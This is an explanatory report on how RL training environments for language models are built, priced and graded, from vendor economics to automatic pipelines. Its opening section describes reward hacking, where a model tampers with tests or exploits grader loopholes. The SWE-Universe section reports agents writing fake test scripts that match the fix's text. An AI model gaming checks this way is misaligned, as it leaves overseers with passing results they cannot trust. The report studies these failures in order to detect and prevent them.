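GRPO makes a model more likely to repeat whatever passes the grader, so the grader's errors also affect what the model learns. A grader may reject good work or accept bad work.

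Suppose 8 of 64 attempts fix a bug correctly, but the tests require a particular error message and only 4 of the fixes use it. Those 4 get an advantage of about +3.9, while the other 4 get −0.26, the same as attempts that fixed nothing. The model learns the error message along with the fix. Such flaws are easy to miss even in well-studied tasks. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of software problems that people had already screened. It found material faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems it checked, according to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), Huxiu's report on the Chinese data industry. The rate among the remaining problems could be quite different, but few laboratories have probably checked their private tasks as closely as outsiders have checked that benchmark.

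A grader that accepts bad work makes reward hacking possible. Suppose a task cannot be solved but has a loophole that the model finds in 2 per cent of attempts. The measured pass rate is then 2 per cent, which clears the usual minimum. By the formula, 73 per cent of groups of 64 attempts count as useful, but they can teach only the loophole. If only one attempt in a group finds it, that attempt gets a large advantage of +7.9.

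Loopholes also spread more easily than real solutions, because a trick that works everywhere is reinforced by every task. Suppose a model attempts each of 100 coding tasks 64 times, and on each task two attempts find the right fix and one tampers with the tests. Training then rewards each of 100 different fixes twice, but rewards the same trick 100 times. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since the fixes have some skills in common.

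Interviewees consistently told Barber and Denain that resistance to reward hacking was the most important mark of an environment's quality, although models had become less prone to it over the previous year. They gave no rates of reward hacking. One founder said that checking a grader for loopholes takes "many many iterations".

Foody said at the Sequoia Capital event that Mercor has the target model attempt a task ten times, scores the attempts, and uses automated checks and human reviewers to see whether the scores are fair. If the model finds a loophole in 2 per cent of attempts, ten attempts will reveal it only 18 per cent of the time. A hundred attempts would reveal it 87 per cent of the time, but a person or another model would have to check them all. The model makes many more attempts during training, so it will find loopholes that the review missed.

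The model also changes as it trains, so a grader that worked for its earlier attempts may not work for later ones. One version of the method in DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath* allows for this by periodically retraining the grading model on the main model's latest answers, with older data making up 10 per cent of the mix.

To build the judge that scored helpfulness for *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs of answers, had a model compare each pair four times in random order, and kept only pairs with a clear winner. It still used preference-based scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final RL stage, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking.

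A sound grader may still fail to check something that matters. R1-Zero's graders checked the final answer and the format, and the model started mixing English and Chinese in its reasoning. DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

### What tasks and environments cost

Several interviewees told Barber and Denain in early 2026 that a task usually cost between $200 and $2,000, though in rare cases a very complex software task could cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website, used as an environment, cost about $20,000, while one interviewee put a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. One such environment can support hundreds of tasks. If each were used for 200 tasks, the simple copy would add $100 to the cost of each task and the complex one $1,500.

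The buyer may also want to keep the environment from its competitors. Two founders independently said that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much, so a vendor that sells non-exclusively needs four or five customers to earn the same amount.

In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) counted more than 35 companies selling environments. Most had fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. OpenAI had bought copies of hundreds of websites, which at $20,000 each would have cost several million dollars, a small sum for a company of its size. Laboratories can also reuse an environment for later models. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic buys from more than a dozen vendors partly to make environments a commodity and push prices down. Google has less need to buy copies of office software because it owns Docs,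 Sheets and Slides.

By mid-2026, Foody was quoting a wider range at the Sequoia Capital event, from $50 to $10,000 per task, with $2,000 as an example for law. He explained that a task taking an expert ten hours at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500 before it adds its margin.

Whether $2,000 is expensive depends on what a laboratory spends on training with the task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, made the case for costly tasks on behalf of Mechanize, which builds them. They looked a year ahead and assumed that an attempt would use 500,000 tokens, that compute was worth the $15 per million tokens that customers paid for the model Grok 4, and that a laboratory would make 64 attempts in each of five training runs:

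500,000 × ($15 ÷ 1,000,000) × 64 × 5 = $2,400

They argued that it makes little sense to spend only $100 on a task when training with it costs $2,400.

Their conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. In their experience, attempts in August 2025 averaged about 100,000 tokens, which gives a cost of $480. They took the figure of 64 attempts from DeepSeek-R1, but it used 16, and with 16 the forecast falls to $600. Sixty-four is still reasonable for later training, since Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned 64 or 128. The price of $15 includes the seller's profit, so it overstates what a laboratory pays to run its own model, although a laboratory short of chips gives up sales when it uses them for training.

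In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, Greenblatt at Redwood Research guessed that a hard software task takes $10 to $1,000 of compute, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to a dollar each. According to Foody's talk, Mercor spent about $500,000 on compute to train the Chinese open model GLM 4.7 on 1,800 office tasks, or roughly $280 per task. If those tasks had cost $2,000 each, the data would have cost about seven times as much as the training. A frontier laboratory with a larger model, longer attempts and several runs would spend more on compute, but the usual assumption that compute costs far more than data doesn't always hold.

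Erdil and colleagues also predicted that laboratories would spend a few thousand dollars per task on their flagship models within about a year. The $2,000 that Foody quoted for law comes close, but his range starts at $50, and Barber and Denain's interviewees put most tasks below $2,000.

### What a billion dollars buys

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Greenblatt worked out what that sum would buy at different prices, and thought a large AI company might reasonably spend a twentieth of its budget this way. The last column below adds the compute needed to train on that many tasks at Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 each:

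| Price of each environment | Number for $1 billion | Compute to train on them all |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 million | $24 billion |
| $1,000 | 1 million | $2.4 billion |
| $10,000 | 100,000 | $240 million |

Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's entire research and development compute in 2026. At Mechanize's estimate, training on 10 million environments would cost more than that, even if the environments themselves were free. At the $280 per environment from Mercor's run, the same training would cost $2.8 billion, which OpenAI could afford. Whether a large supply of cheap environments would help therefore depends largely on how long each attempt is and how many attempts each task needs.

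Greenblatt estimates that $100 pays for about an hour of a decent software engineer's time. That is not long to write a task, let alone test its grader for loopholes. He expected developers to make environments in batches, with one piece of work producing many similar tasks. This lowers the cost of each task but reduces variety. Building good environments much more cheaply would probably require models to do most of the work.

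Good tasks also take time to make, even when there is money to pay for them. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't especially hard, but that "managing them and doing quality control is hard". Another said the only thing holding back the company's revenue was the difficulty of adding tasks at the required quality. Managers have to keep contractors motivated and make sure they aren't pasting in a model's answers. A good task writer needs to know the subject and have a sense of what current models can't quite do, and few people have both.

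Suppliers of cheap data can pad it out if the buyer doesn't check. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes a Chinese order worth 5 million yuan (about $740,000) that passed through layers of subcontractors until the workers were paid 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. They labelled the first 5 per cent carefully and padded out the rest. Chinese model developers have responded by training with and without each supplier's data to see whether it helps, and blacklisting suppliers whose data doesn't. This is a better test than inspecting samples, but it requires a training run for each supplier.

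### Spending and human labour in late 2026

Nobody publishes a total for spending on RL environments, but the finances of the companies that sell them give an idea of its growth. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises a financial document that The Information obtained from one of these companies, Mercor. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70 per cent on a year earlier, and 91 per cent of it came from AI developers. By June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year, and the company expected $2.8 billion by the end of the year. These figures include evaluations and human feedback as well as environments.

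They also help us judge Foody's claim that some frontier laboratories might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 each, one such customer would spend $100 million a month, while Mercor's total revenue in June was about $167 million. So either very few laboratories buy on that scale or most of the tasks cost far less than $2,000.

Investors expect the growth to continue. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced in November that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its October 2025 valuation. The valuation of AfterQuery, a smaller rival, rose from $300 million in April to a reported $3.2 billion in September, according to TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*. These valuations depend on expected sales and are weak evidence of how useful the data is.

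Estimates for China are harder to reconcile. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays a Forbes report that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, some of it on RL environments. Huxiu puts the core Chinese budget for advanced training data at no more than about 2 billion yuan, or $300 million. Both could be right if Huxiu's figure excludes purchases abroad, but uncertainty this large is typical of the industry.

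The amount of human work was still growing in 2026. Foody told the Sequoia Capital audience that Mercor's experts had worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter, and that growth was accelerating. That equals about 4,800 people working full time. Hours are a better measure than the more than five million experts Mercor counts in its network, who would have averaged only half an hour each over the quarter. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, or very roughly $80 to $130 per hour worked, depending on how much of the first half's revenue came in the second quarter.

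The people hired for this work have also become more expensive. Early data companies hired large crowds to label pictures and choose between chatbot answers. By October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mechanize had predicted that laboratories would rely on full-time specialists instead of casual contractors, and there are signs of this. Huxiu reports that Handshake AI, another supplier, employs about 800 experts full time.

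Foody argues that people will remain essential because only they can measure what is beyond a model's abilities. He said that a model asked to write scoring criteria for its own mistakes might get half of them wrong, which would make them too noisy for training. He makes exceptions for mathematics, some coding, and cybersecurity, where an attacking model and a defending model can test each other. Foody has a financial interest in this view because he sells human expertise, but it is consistent with the earlier calculation of how much damage an unreliable grader does on hard tasks.

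Models are nonetheless taking over part of the work. Foody says Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries. Those salaries exclude pay for the contractors who write most of the tasks, so the ratio doesn't show that models have replaced them. Mercor's gross margin may be a better guide. According to 茄子, it rose from about 27 per cent in 2025 to 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, and the company forecasts 46 per cent for 2027 and 56 per cent for 2030.

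If contractors' pay makes up nearly all of Mercor's direct costs, their share of each dollar of revenue would fall from about 67 cents to 54 cents by 2027. Total payments to them would still grow if revenue rose by more than about a quarter. Some of the fall in their share may come from selling the same dataset to several customers, which Mercor has spent hundreds of millions of dollars preparing to do, so the fall would not prove that models were doing the experts' work. For now, the industry is using more human labour as well as more AI.

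## How AI systems build environments automatically

People charge hundreds or thousands of dollars to build a good task. AI systems can now build simple ones for a few cents each, and have produced hundreds of thousands of software tasks. Models that train on these tasks improve. But in most published experiments, a small model trains in environments that a larger model built, and the small model may improve only because it is catching up with the larger one.

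### From a website's name to a working environment

Agent World Model (AWM), a pipeline from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and the data company Snowflake, builds working imitations of apps such as online shops and travel sites. A model operates these apps by calling tools (small programs that do things like look up an order) rather than by clicking on a screen. The tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from Anthropic for connecting models to software. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes each step of the pipeline, and the code is public.

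People supply little more than the names of 100 popular websites. OpenAI's GPT-5 does most of the rest, in roughly the order a software team would follow:

1. GPT-5 invents scenarios, using the website names as a starting point. A model keeps only those that involve creating and changing records, so news sites drop out. The pipeline then removes near-duplicates and limits common types such as shops, until it has 1,000 scenarios.
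2. For each scenario, GPT-5 writes ten tasks that a user might want done, with details such as product numbers. The tasks assume that the user has already logged in.
3. It designs a database with only the tables those tasks need, and fills it with sample records that make every task possible. A task about refunding an order, for instance, needs an order to refund.
4. It lists the tools the tasks require and then writes the code behind them. The average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code.
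5. For each task, it writes grading code that compares the database before and after an attempt.

The pipeline runs each piece of code as soon as GPT-5 has written it. If the code crashes, GPT-5 gets the error message and tries again, up to five times. More than 85 per cent of the pieces passed this check at the first attempt. The check misses code that runs but does the wrong thing, such as a refund tool that marks an order as refunded without returning the money.

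Mistakes of that kind are common. When two newer models reviewed 100 finished environments, GPT-5.1 found bugs in 74 per cent of them and judged 14 per cent of the tasks impossible as a result, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 found bugs in 83 per cent and judged 11.5 per cent of the tasks impossible. Most bugs did less harm, since many affect only unusual inputs. About 4 per cent of attempts during training ran into an environment error.

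Wang and colleagues put the cost at $57 per 100 samples, or about 57 cents for an environment with ten tasks. It is unclear whether this covers the grading code for all ten tasks or only one, but even if it covers only one, the full cost is under 80 cents. At 6 to 8 cents each, the tasks are at least 2,500 times cheaper than those laboratories buy from people. The generated tasks are also much smaller. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed 8.5 steps on average and completed 63 per cent of them.

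### What training in AWM achieved

Wang and colleagues used 526 of the environments to train three sizes of Alibaba's open Qwen3 model with GRPO. They then tested the models on three benchmarks that AWM does not imitate. BFCLv3 checks whether a model calls the right tools correctly, τ²-bench has it serve airline, retail and telecom customers, and MCP-Universe uses real online services such as maps and financial data. The table gives percentage scores before and after training:

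| Benchmark | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | 54.9 → 64.5 | 53.8 → 65.9 | 61.3 → 70.2 |
| τ²-bench | 15.8 → 22.6 | 26.4 → 33.5 | 36.7 → 39.0 |
| MCP-Universe | 6.2 → 6.7 | 6.7 → 11.2 | 8.4 → 12.3 |

All nine scores rose, but the gains were largest on easy tasks. On BFCLv3, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 26.7 points on tasks that needed few tool calls and only 1.1 points on those that needed many. On τ²-bench, the corresponding gains were 9.3 and 4.5 points.

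The BFCLv3 gains may also reflect the test set-up more than the model's ability. A rival team from Renmin University of China and ByteDance retested the 8-billion-parameter model on a newer version of BFCL, and it scored 40.0, slightly below the untrained model's 40.4 (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Agent-World*).

The likely explanation is that Wang and colleagues made models call tools through two generic commands, one to list the tools and one to use them. With these commands, the model scored 59.6 on one group of simple requests before training and 80.4 after. Dong and colleagues, whose set-up follows the official scoring, got 90.2 from the untrained model on the group of the same name. So the training probably did more to help the model cope with an unfamiliar interface than to teach it to choose and use tools.

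The two teams' BFCL results also differ for EnvScaler, another pipeline, which generates code for 191 environments from existing sets of tasks. An 8-billion-parameter model trained in them scored 17 points below the same model without that training in Wang and colleagues' tests, but 7 points above it in the rival team's tests. The teams largely agree on τ²-bench, where AWM raised the score by 7 to 8 points and EnvScaler by 12 to 13, although Wang and colleagues suspect that EnvScaler's source tasks overlap with that benchmark.

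The design of the grader made a large difference. Because AWM's environments have bugs, GPT-5 reviews the grading code's findings along with the trajectory, then decides whether the model completed the task and whether the environment caused any failure. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 64.5 on BFCLv3 when trained with this combination, 55.7 with the code alone, and 51.9 with GPT-5 judging from the trajectory alone, which was below its score before training.

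The number of environments mattered too. Training in only 10 made the model much worse, probably because it learned the quirks of those 10. This is a reason to build environments automatically, even if each is a little worse than one a person would build. AWM has 1,000 environments, far more than earlier sets of this type, such as AutoEnv, which has 36 game-like worlds.

### Software tasks come with a known solution

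AWM invents its apps and has no proven solution against which to test a grader. Existing software projects provide both real programs and proven solutions. Programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub submit changes as pull requests, and an accepted pull request that fixes a bug records the program before the fix and the fix itself. An AI system can turn this record into a task by restoring the old version and asking a model to repair it.

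Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, did this with a system called Scale-SWE. It started from 6 million pull requests in 5,200 projects and divided the work among three agents:

- One agent installs the project in an isolated container. It reads the set-up files, tries to run the program and works through the error messages.
- Another writes tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. It also collects tests that passed before and must still pass.
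- The last agent describes the problem without giving away the fix. It sees the tests, so it can mention anything they require, such as the name of a new function.

Scale-SWE also deletes later versions from the project's history so that a model can't copy the programmer's fix. It then keeps a task only if the old code fails the tests and the fixed code passes them, which leaves 100,000 tasks. Four doctoral students checked a random 100 and found 94 valid. With a sample that small, the true share of faulty tasks could plausibly be between about 3 and 13 per cent.

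A bad grader can pass this check even when the solution is known. In *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Alibaba's Qwen team found that building agents sometimes write a script that searches the source code for the wording of the fix and never runs the program. Such a script rejects the old code and accepts the new, but it would also reject a correct fix with different wording. Claude Opus 4.5 produced a script that distinguished the two versions for 85.0 per cent of pull requests, but this fell to 77.8 per cent after the team removed the fakes, which made up about one in twelve of the scripts that had seemed to work.

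To detect fake scripts, the Qwen team had a model inspect each one while the building agent was still working. If a script was fake, the agent had to try again. To keep costs down, the team also trained its own builder, which activates only about 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters at a time. It succeeded on 78.4 per cent of pull requests, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.5. The team used it to build 807,693 environments from nearly 53,000 projects in many programming languages.

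All of these checks can miss faults in how the instructions relate to the tests. *daVinci-Env* (2026), another project that builds software tasks, gives two examples. In one, the instructions call for checking a full identifier, but the tests pass on its first seven characters. In the other, the instructions name the file and the exact text to change, so the model has nothing to work out.

### Starting from real services

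Agent-World, which is unrelated to AWM, tries to make office and consumer environments more realistic. Dong and colleagues start with published specifications of real MCP services, tool documentation and companies' product requirement documents. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B then searches the web for real data on each theme, organizes it into a database and writes tools for it. This produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools.

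It creates tasks in two ways. It can run a sensible chain of tools, record the result and then write a request that the chain would answer, which guarantees that a solution exists. Or it can write a request first and then a program that solves it, which allows for tasks with loops and conditions.

The quality checks are fairly loose. Agent-World keeps a tool if it passes more than half of its own tests. It keeps a task if an agent solves it in at least two of five attempts, which removes nearly everything at the edge of that agent's ability. A task the agent solves 5 per cent of the time would have only about a 2 per cent chance of being kept.

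The Qwen3 models first learned to imitate 40,000 trajectories from Doubao-Seed-1.8, a ByteDance model, and then trained on 5,000 synthetic tasks with GRPO. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 40.4 to 51.4 on the newer BFCL and from 2.4 to 8.9 on MCP-Mark, a hard test that uses real services.

Agent-World's gain on τ²-bench is smaller than reported. Dong and colleagues give a rise from 26.2 to 61.8, but 61.8 matches the average of the retail and telecom parts alone. The averages for the untrained model and the rival systems also include the airline part, on which Agent-World did worst. With all three parts, Agent-World scores 54.6, which is still more than double the starting score and well above the scores of AWM and EnvScaler. It is hard to say how much of the gain came from the environments, because neither rival's result isolates the effect of imitating Doubao-Seed-1.8.

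### Running an environment with code or with a model

All of these environments run on code. A developer could instead have a language model simulate the environment by reading each tool call and making up a plausible reply, as *ASTRA*'s emulator does when a real tool is unavailable. A survey by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, calls the first kind symbolic and the second neural.

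A simulated environment takes almost no work to build, but it is expensive to run. Each training step in AWM involves 1,024 attempts. If an attempt takes 8.5 tool calls, a simulator would have to answer about 8,700 calls per step, or more than 800,000 over AWM's 96 training steps. A program answers them at almost no cost. AWM does use GPT-5 to grade attempts, but it needs only one judgement per attempt, which costs about $1.80 per training step.

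Code is also more consistent than a simulator. If a model cancels an order in AWM, the database changes and every later query reflects it. A simulator has to infer the cancellation from the conversation. If it later treats the order as active, the model may fail the task despite acting correctly, and GRPO will discourage those correct actions.

Wang and colleagues trained the same models on the same tasks and tools, either in code environments or in environments simulated by GPT-5. Training with code led to higher overall scores for every model size on every benchmark. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 52.5 on BFCLv3 after simulated training, slightly below its score before training, and 65.9 after training with code. The gap was much smaller on τ²-bench, with 31.3 after simulated training and 33.5 after training with code.

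The best argument for simulating environments with a language model is realism, because code can respond only in ways its author planned for. A program can't easily play an annoyed customer who changes their mind, which is why τ²-bench uses a language model as the customer. Wang and colleagues left conversation and web browsing out of AWM. It probably makes sense to use code to keep the records and a language model to simulate the people.

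Developers can also train models with real tools where this is safe and cheap enough. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model with real web search and coding tools, and built synthetic environments only for other kinds of work.

### What developers have disclosed

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) is good evidence that a leading developer makes serious use of automatically built environments. DeepSeek trained the model on about 85,000 agent tasks. Agents based on the same model wrote the questions for 50,275 search tasks and set up the software for 24,667 coding tasks. Only 4,417 tasks, in 1,827 environments, were fully synthetic.

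DeepSeek looked for tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. In its example, a user wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel or restaurant, with spending limits that depend on the hotel's price. Finding a plan that satisfies every condition takes a long search, but a short program can check any given plan.

The building agent first collects data and writes tools. It then proposes an easy task, along with a program that solves it and another that checks the answer. The solving program can use only the tools that the model being trained will have, so a working solution proves that the task is possible. The agent then makes the task harder step by step, updating both programs and adding tools if necessary. Finally, DeepSeek discarded every task that its model failed in all 100 attempts.

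This filter is far looser than Agent-World's and keeps tasks that the model almost never solves. It also keeps some tasks that are impossible to solve as intended but have a loophole.

DeepSeek then took a version of the model that had completed only the imitation stage and trained it with RL on only the synthetic tasks. It improved substantially on τ²-bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe. A version trained with RL only on search and coding did not improve on these tests, so models learned something from the synthetic environments that they had not learned from the larger sets of real ones.

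By September 2026, DeepSeek was relying on the method much more heavily. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the company introduced no new post-training algorithms and that better synthetic data and environments explain "essentially all of the observed gains" from post-training. For coding tasks, one agent plans the task and its tests, another sets it up, several more attempt it, and an inspector reads their trajectories for errors and loopholes. A repair agent fixes what the inspector finds, and the task goes through the checks again. DeepSeek also trains the model to build harder and more accurate tasks, an ability it calls "far from perfect".

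If a company leaves the algorithm alone, its gains have to come from something else, but not necessarily from better tasks. DeepSeek also reports that performance kept rising as it put more computing power into RL, and it does not separate the effect of better tasks from that of more practice.

Other Chinese developers describe similar systems. *GLM-5* (2026) covers pipelines that automatically build environments for software repair and command-line work, as well as an environment for making slides. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) adds a way to reuse environments that have already passed their checks, for example by planting a new fault in one or pairing it with a different task. This avoids repeating the set-up, which is often the step most likely to fail, but it adds less variety than a new project would.

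### What people still do

People still choose the raw material, even where they no longer write the tasks. Scale-SWE depends on millions of fixes that programmers wrote for their own reasons, and Agent-World depends on services that companies had already designed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's pipelines start partly from work sessions and failure reports that employees and outside partners send in. Experts may need to do more in specialised fields. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a paper on an engineering model, builds semiconductor environments from work scenarios that experts have reviewed.

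Methods that build environments automatically from existing material are harder to apply outside software. Public code repositories contain problems, solutions and often tests that a program can run. A law firm's case files or a hospital's scheduling decisions rarely come with such tests, and few of them are public.

People also have to judge whether an environment resembles the system it imitates. According to Li and colleagues, the field has established ways to check that environments work correctly, but has done much less to measure their variety, difficulty and realism. The average AWM environment, for example, has 129 records across 18 or 19 tables, or about seven per table. A model can handle a shop with seven orders by reading all of them, a habit that would fail in a shop with a million.

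Graders need human audits too, because models' checks are not yet reliable. The Qwen team built an agent to judge the quality of its tasks, and it agreed with human labels 78.7 per cent of the time. Suppose a fifth of the tasks are faulty and the agent is equally accurate on good and bad ones. Discarding everything it rejects would cut the faulty share from 20 to about 6 per cent, but would also remove about a fifth of the good tasks. That loss is acceptable when tasks cost a few cents each. But the team could measure the agent's accuracy only because people had labelled a set of tasks by hand.

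### Whether small models are only catching up

If a strong model writes and grades the tasks, a weaker model that practises on them may simply be acquiring what the strong model could already do. Automatic environments would then have the same limit as distillation and do little for the best models. The experiments differ in how vulnerable they are to this objection:

| System | Builder | Stronger model to imitate | Model trained | Score before and after |
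|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-SWE | DeepSeek V3.1 and V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | SWE-bench Verified: 22 → 64 |
| Agent-World | GPT-OSS-120B | Doubao-Seed-1.8 | Qwen3, 8 billion | τ²-bench: 26.2 → 54.6 |
| AWM | GPT-5, which also grades | None | Qwen3, 8 billion | τ²-bench: 26.4 → 33.5 |
| SWE-Universe (RL) | Qwen's 80-billion-parameter builder | None | Qwen3, 30 billion | SWE-bench Multilingual: about 32 → 42 |
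| DeepSeek-V3.2 (synthetic tasks only) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | None in the RL stage | DeepSeek-V3.2 after imitation | Higher on three tool-use tests |

The objection applies most to Scale-SWE. Its 42-point gain came from training a student model to imitate 71,498 successful trajectories by DeepSeek-V3.2, which scores 73.1 on the same benchmark, and the student still scored lower than DeepSeek-V3.2. As a control, Zhao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 solve tasks from SWE-Gym, an older set of only 2,400, and trained the same student model on the results. It reached 54.8, so about 33 of the 42 points came from imitating DeepSeek-V3.2 on existing tasks, and the 100,000 new tasks added about 9.

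Agent-World's 8-billion-parameter model trained in environments built by GPT-OSS-120B. It roughly matches that larger model on τ²-bench (54.6 against 55.0) and beats it on MCP-Mark (8.9 against 4.7). But it also learned by imitating Doubao-Seed-1.8, so these scores can't be credited to the environments alone.

AWM's models learned only from their own attempts, but GPT-5 still influenced them by choosing the tasks and judging the results. The small gain on hard BFCLv3 tasks suggests that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. The 8-billion-parameter model never solved 24 per cent of its tasks during training, though some of those were probably impossible.

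The objection is weaker in software because the builder does not supply the solutions. When Chen and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model with RL, it learned from its own attempts at problems that human programmers had solved. The builder has to install a project and run its tests, which is easier than fixing the project's hardest bugs. A strong model could therefore build tasks that it cannot reliably solve. The team also applied its method to its flagship model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which scored 75.3 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. They did not report the model's score without the method.

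DeepSeek-V3.2 is the best evidence that a model can build problems it usually can't solve. DeepSeek used an experimental version of the model to build tasks for the model's own training. In a sample of 50 tasks, that version solved only 12 per cent at the first try, while GPT-5 solved 62 per cent. GPT-5 solved 82 per cent when it had four tries, so most of the tasks must be sound rather than badly written. A model can build problems this hard because it adds the difficulty gradually and has a working solution at every step.

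DeepSeek-V3.2 may still have been catching up with stronger models, even though it didn't copy their answers to these tasks. It was behind the best models at using tools, and even after its full training it scored 38.0 on MCP-Mark, compared with 50.9 for GPT-5. The environments may have taught it skills that the leading American laboratories had already trained into their models in other ways, including with environments of their own. To show that the method advances the frontier, a laboratory would have to train its best model in environments built by that model, and compare it with a copy trained with the same compute on the laboratory's existing tasks.

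## Environment builders that adapt to the model being trained

A fixed set of training tasks becomes less useful as the model improves, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from tasks it always passes. A laboratory can reorder its tasks or repeat the ones the model still fails, but eventually it needs new tasks suited to the model's current ability. An adaptive builder uses the model's results to decide what to build next.

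### What to reward a builder for

If the builder is a model, developers can train it with RL, but they have to choose its reward carefully. According to the investment firm Amplify Partners, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has pointed out two mistakes. A builder rewarded whenever the learner fails will set impossible tasks, and one rewarded when the learner succeeds half the time can simply have it guess coin flips.

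Rewarding regret avoids both problems. Regret is the gap between the best achievable score on a task and the learner's score:

regret = best achievable score − learner's score

| Task | Best achievable score | Learner's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Already mastered | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Guessing a coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Solvable, but the learner usually fails | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

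The builder gets the most reward for solvable tasks that the learner has not yet solved. As the learner masters them, the regret on those tasks falls to zero and the builder has to find others.

Nobody knows the best achievable score on a new task, so developers have to estimate it. PAIRED (2020), which introduced this approach under the name unsupervised environment design, estimated it with a second learner. One model laid out mazes and two others tried to solve them. The builder's reward was the second learner's score minus the first's, so it got no reward for mazes that neither could solve. The mazes became steadily more complex, and the first learner got better at unfamiliar ones. ACCEL (2022) made small edits to existing levels and kept those with high regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the learner's own, so difficulty built up gradually. Both systems worked in simple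 game worlds where the builder could change only a few things, such as the position of a wall, whereas a language model can write a whole world as a program.

### How SPADE trains a designer and a solver together

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, applied regret to environments that a language model writes. The same model, with the same weights, both designs the environments and acts in them. In the main experiments the environments are text games, and training repeats these steps:

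1. The designer gets a passage from a collection of 15,000 mathematics and science documents, plus some earlier games that had high regret. It writes a new game as a Python program, including the rules and the scoring.
2. It writes a hint of a few sentences that gives the key idea but not the answer.
3. Software discards programs that don't run.
4. The solver plays each remaining game 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it. The difference between the two average scores is the estimate of regret.
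5. GRPO updates the model for both roles. After four training steps, the designer writes a new set of 24 games.

The solver with a hint replaces PAIRED's second learner. In one game, the solver always failed without the hint and always succeeded with it, so the regret was 1. In another, the hint raised its average score from 0.30 to 0.65, so the regret was 0.35.

A hint can make regret look higher than it is. Suppose the game is to guess a secret number, and the hint narrows it down to two possibilities. The solver does much better with the hint, but no skill it could learn would help it without one. SPADE therefore bases only 40 per cent of the designer's reward on regret. The other 60 per cent depends on how often the solver wins, and the designer gets all of it if the win rate is between 40 and 60 per cent. This makes the secret number game less rewarding, because the solver hardly ever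 guesses the number without the hint. The coin flip could still earn the designer 60 per cent of the maximum, because the solver should win about half the time.

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models this way and compared them with copies trained for the same 400 steps on fixed sets of environments. One set consisted of games that the same model had written in advance. The other was RLVE, a set of 400 environments that people had engineered with adjustable difficulty. The table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and puzzles:

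| Model size | Before training | Own games, fixed | RLVE | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 8 billion | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| 30 billion | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

Games that the model wrote in advance barely helped, while games that it kept adapting helped a good deal. The comparison matched training steps but not compute, because the hints alone add 16 attempts per game to the 64 that the solver makes without them.

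SPADE's lead over RLVE is much larger for the biggest model, which could mean that adaptation becomes more valuable with scale. But part of that lead exists because RLVE training lowered the model's scores on four of the eight tests. If those scores had stayed level, SPADE's lead would have been about 4 points instead of 5.3. Most of SPADE's own gain came from the four sets of puzzles, where the biggest model improved by an average of 13 points, compared with 3 on the other tests.

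The experiment also gives some evidence on whether small models improve only by catching up with a stronger builder. Liu and colleagues trained the 30-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of games written by GPT-5.5, a much stronger model. The smaller model's average score rose by 2.8 points, compared with 8.1 for SPADE, where no stronger model wrote the games or the hints. The fit between task and learner seems to have mattered more than the strength of the builder. The comparison doesn't isolate that effect, though, because GPT-5.5 also worked without the memory of earlier games.

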